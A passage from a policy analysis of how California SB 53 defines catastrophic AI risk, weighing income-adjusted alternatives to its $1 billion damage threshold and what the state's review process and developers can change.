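| $1 billion of well-being loss, against each country's own average (*Unbreakable*) | 31,000 | 1.25 million | Rich city only |
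| $1 billion of losses weighted by income, power of one | 50,000 | 50,000 | Both |
| 6,250 life-years, counting damage only (Noy) | 50,000 | 50,000 | Both |
| 50,000 people without a home or essential service for a week | 50,000 | 50,000 | Both |

Most of the rules would count an attack on the whole poor city, so the choice between them depends more on their drawbacks and on how they treat smaller events.

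### What adjustment costs

Income data arrive late. The EU fund's amounts for 2024 use national income from 2022, and figures on American states' taxable resources are also two years old. For Albania, Bulgaria, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Romania and Türkiye, the Commission could not use Eurostat's income statistics and took figures from its own economic database. The amounts for Ukraine and Moldova were not yet ready. The delay usually matters little, because incomes tend to change by a few percent a year, while the two cities' incomes differ by a factor of 40. The main exception is a currency collapse like Egypt's in 2016, but even a threshold set twice too high would be much closer to the right one than $1 billion.

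The loss is harder to estimate than the income. Eichner, Steuer and Löw (2017), in *Making historic loss data comparable over time and place*, write that comparing disasters requires the same estimation methods everywhere and some correction for small events that earlier records missed. After the floods in Valencia in October 2024, Spain estimated its direct damage at €20.28 billion and the European Commission accepted €18.08 billion. A difference of that size could decide whether a smaller event meets a threshold, whether fixed or adjusted.

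The choice of weights is open to dispute. With the rich city's income as the reference, an attack on the poor city crosses the threshold after 316,000 victims if the power is 0.5, 50,000 if it is one, and 7,900 if it is 1.5. Economists reasonably disagree across this range, and a company facing a duty would have reason to prefer the lowest power. A legislature could write one power into the law, as it did with the $1 billion figure. But it would then have to defend that choice, whereas the value judgment in a plain dollar amount goes unnoticed.

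Developers also need to know beforehand which harms they must assess. A published table would make each country's threshold easy to look up, but a developer assessing a new model rarely knows which country an attacker would choose. The safe course would be to use the lowest amount in the table. Under Munich Re's steps, that would be $33 million, the amount for a low-income country. Under a pure share of national income, it would be less than $600,000, and any model useful to hackers could plausibly cause more damage than that. A rule based on income therefore needs a floor, such as a minimum number of victims.

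FEMA's experience shows why a threshold can be too low. The agency wrote in 2020 that damage to a single building or a washed-out dirt road could be enough for a federal disaster declaration in a small state. When Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, FEMA had 692 disasters and emergencies open, and it had begun that season with nearly 30% of its staff working on smaller ones. California's Office of Emergency Services could face a similar problem if developers had to report many minor incidents. But most of SB 53's duties concern what companies write about future risks, so a lower threshold would mainly add work for the developers, and those subject to the full set of duties have more than $500 million in revenue. Lowering the threshold would be a much larger change in Anthropic's draft bill, where it limits when the government can block a model.

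A fixed amount falls behind prices and incomes unless lawmakers index it. FEMA kept its threshold at $1 per resident from 1986 to 1999, when income per person was 145% above the 1983 figure the agency had based it on. GAO calculated that 44% of the 508 declarations it examined from 2004 to 2011 would not have met the threshold if it had kept up with incomes. At 3% inflation, SB 53's $1 billion would lose about a third of its value in 13 years. That would make the damage trigger easier to reach everywhere, but the gap between the two cities would stay the same.

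None of the income adjustments fixes the narrow definition of damage. Costa Rica reportedly lost $30 million a day in the 2022 cyberattack. At that rate, its losses would have passed 0.6% of GDP in two weeks if the law counted lost trade, but hardly any of them would count under SB 53's wording. For attacks of this kind, counting wages and lost business would do more than any income adjustment, but a law would need both changes to treat Costa Rica like Britain.

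### What California's yearly review can change

SB 53's yearly review of definitions does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology could recommend changing the computing power or revenue thresholds, which determine which companies have to assess catastrophic risks, but it has no mandate to recommend changing which harms count.

The department only makes recommendations, and the legislature decides. The department could mention the damage trigger in its report, since it must also assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but legislators could ignore the comment as outside the department's task.

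*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's online collection, requires the department to consider whether companies can tell in advance that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Legislators who apply the same tests to the damage trigger would probably reject weights and the life-years index. A count of people without homes or services would do better, especially if the law listed the services. A table of amounts by income group would also be easy to check if the state published it every year.

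Developers could use additional thresholds without waiting for an amendment. The law lets them use several tiers of thresholds to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and a large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body adopted a trigger based on the number of people harmed, each large developer would have to explain how it approaches that standard. A developer could also publish such a trigger on its own and voluntarily assess smaller disasters in poorer countries. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, so an honest estimate that turned out wrong should not expose the company to a penalty.
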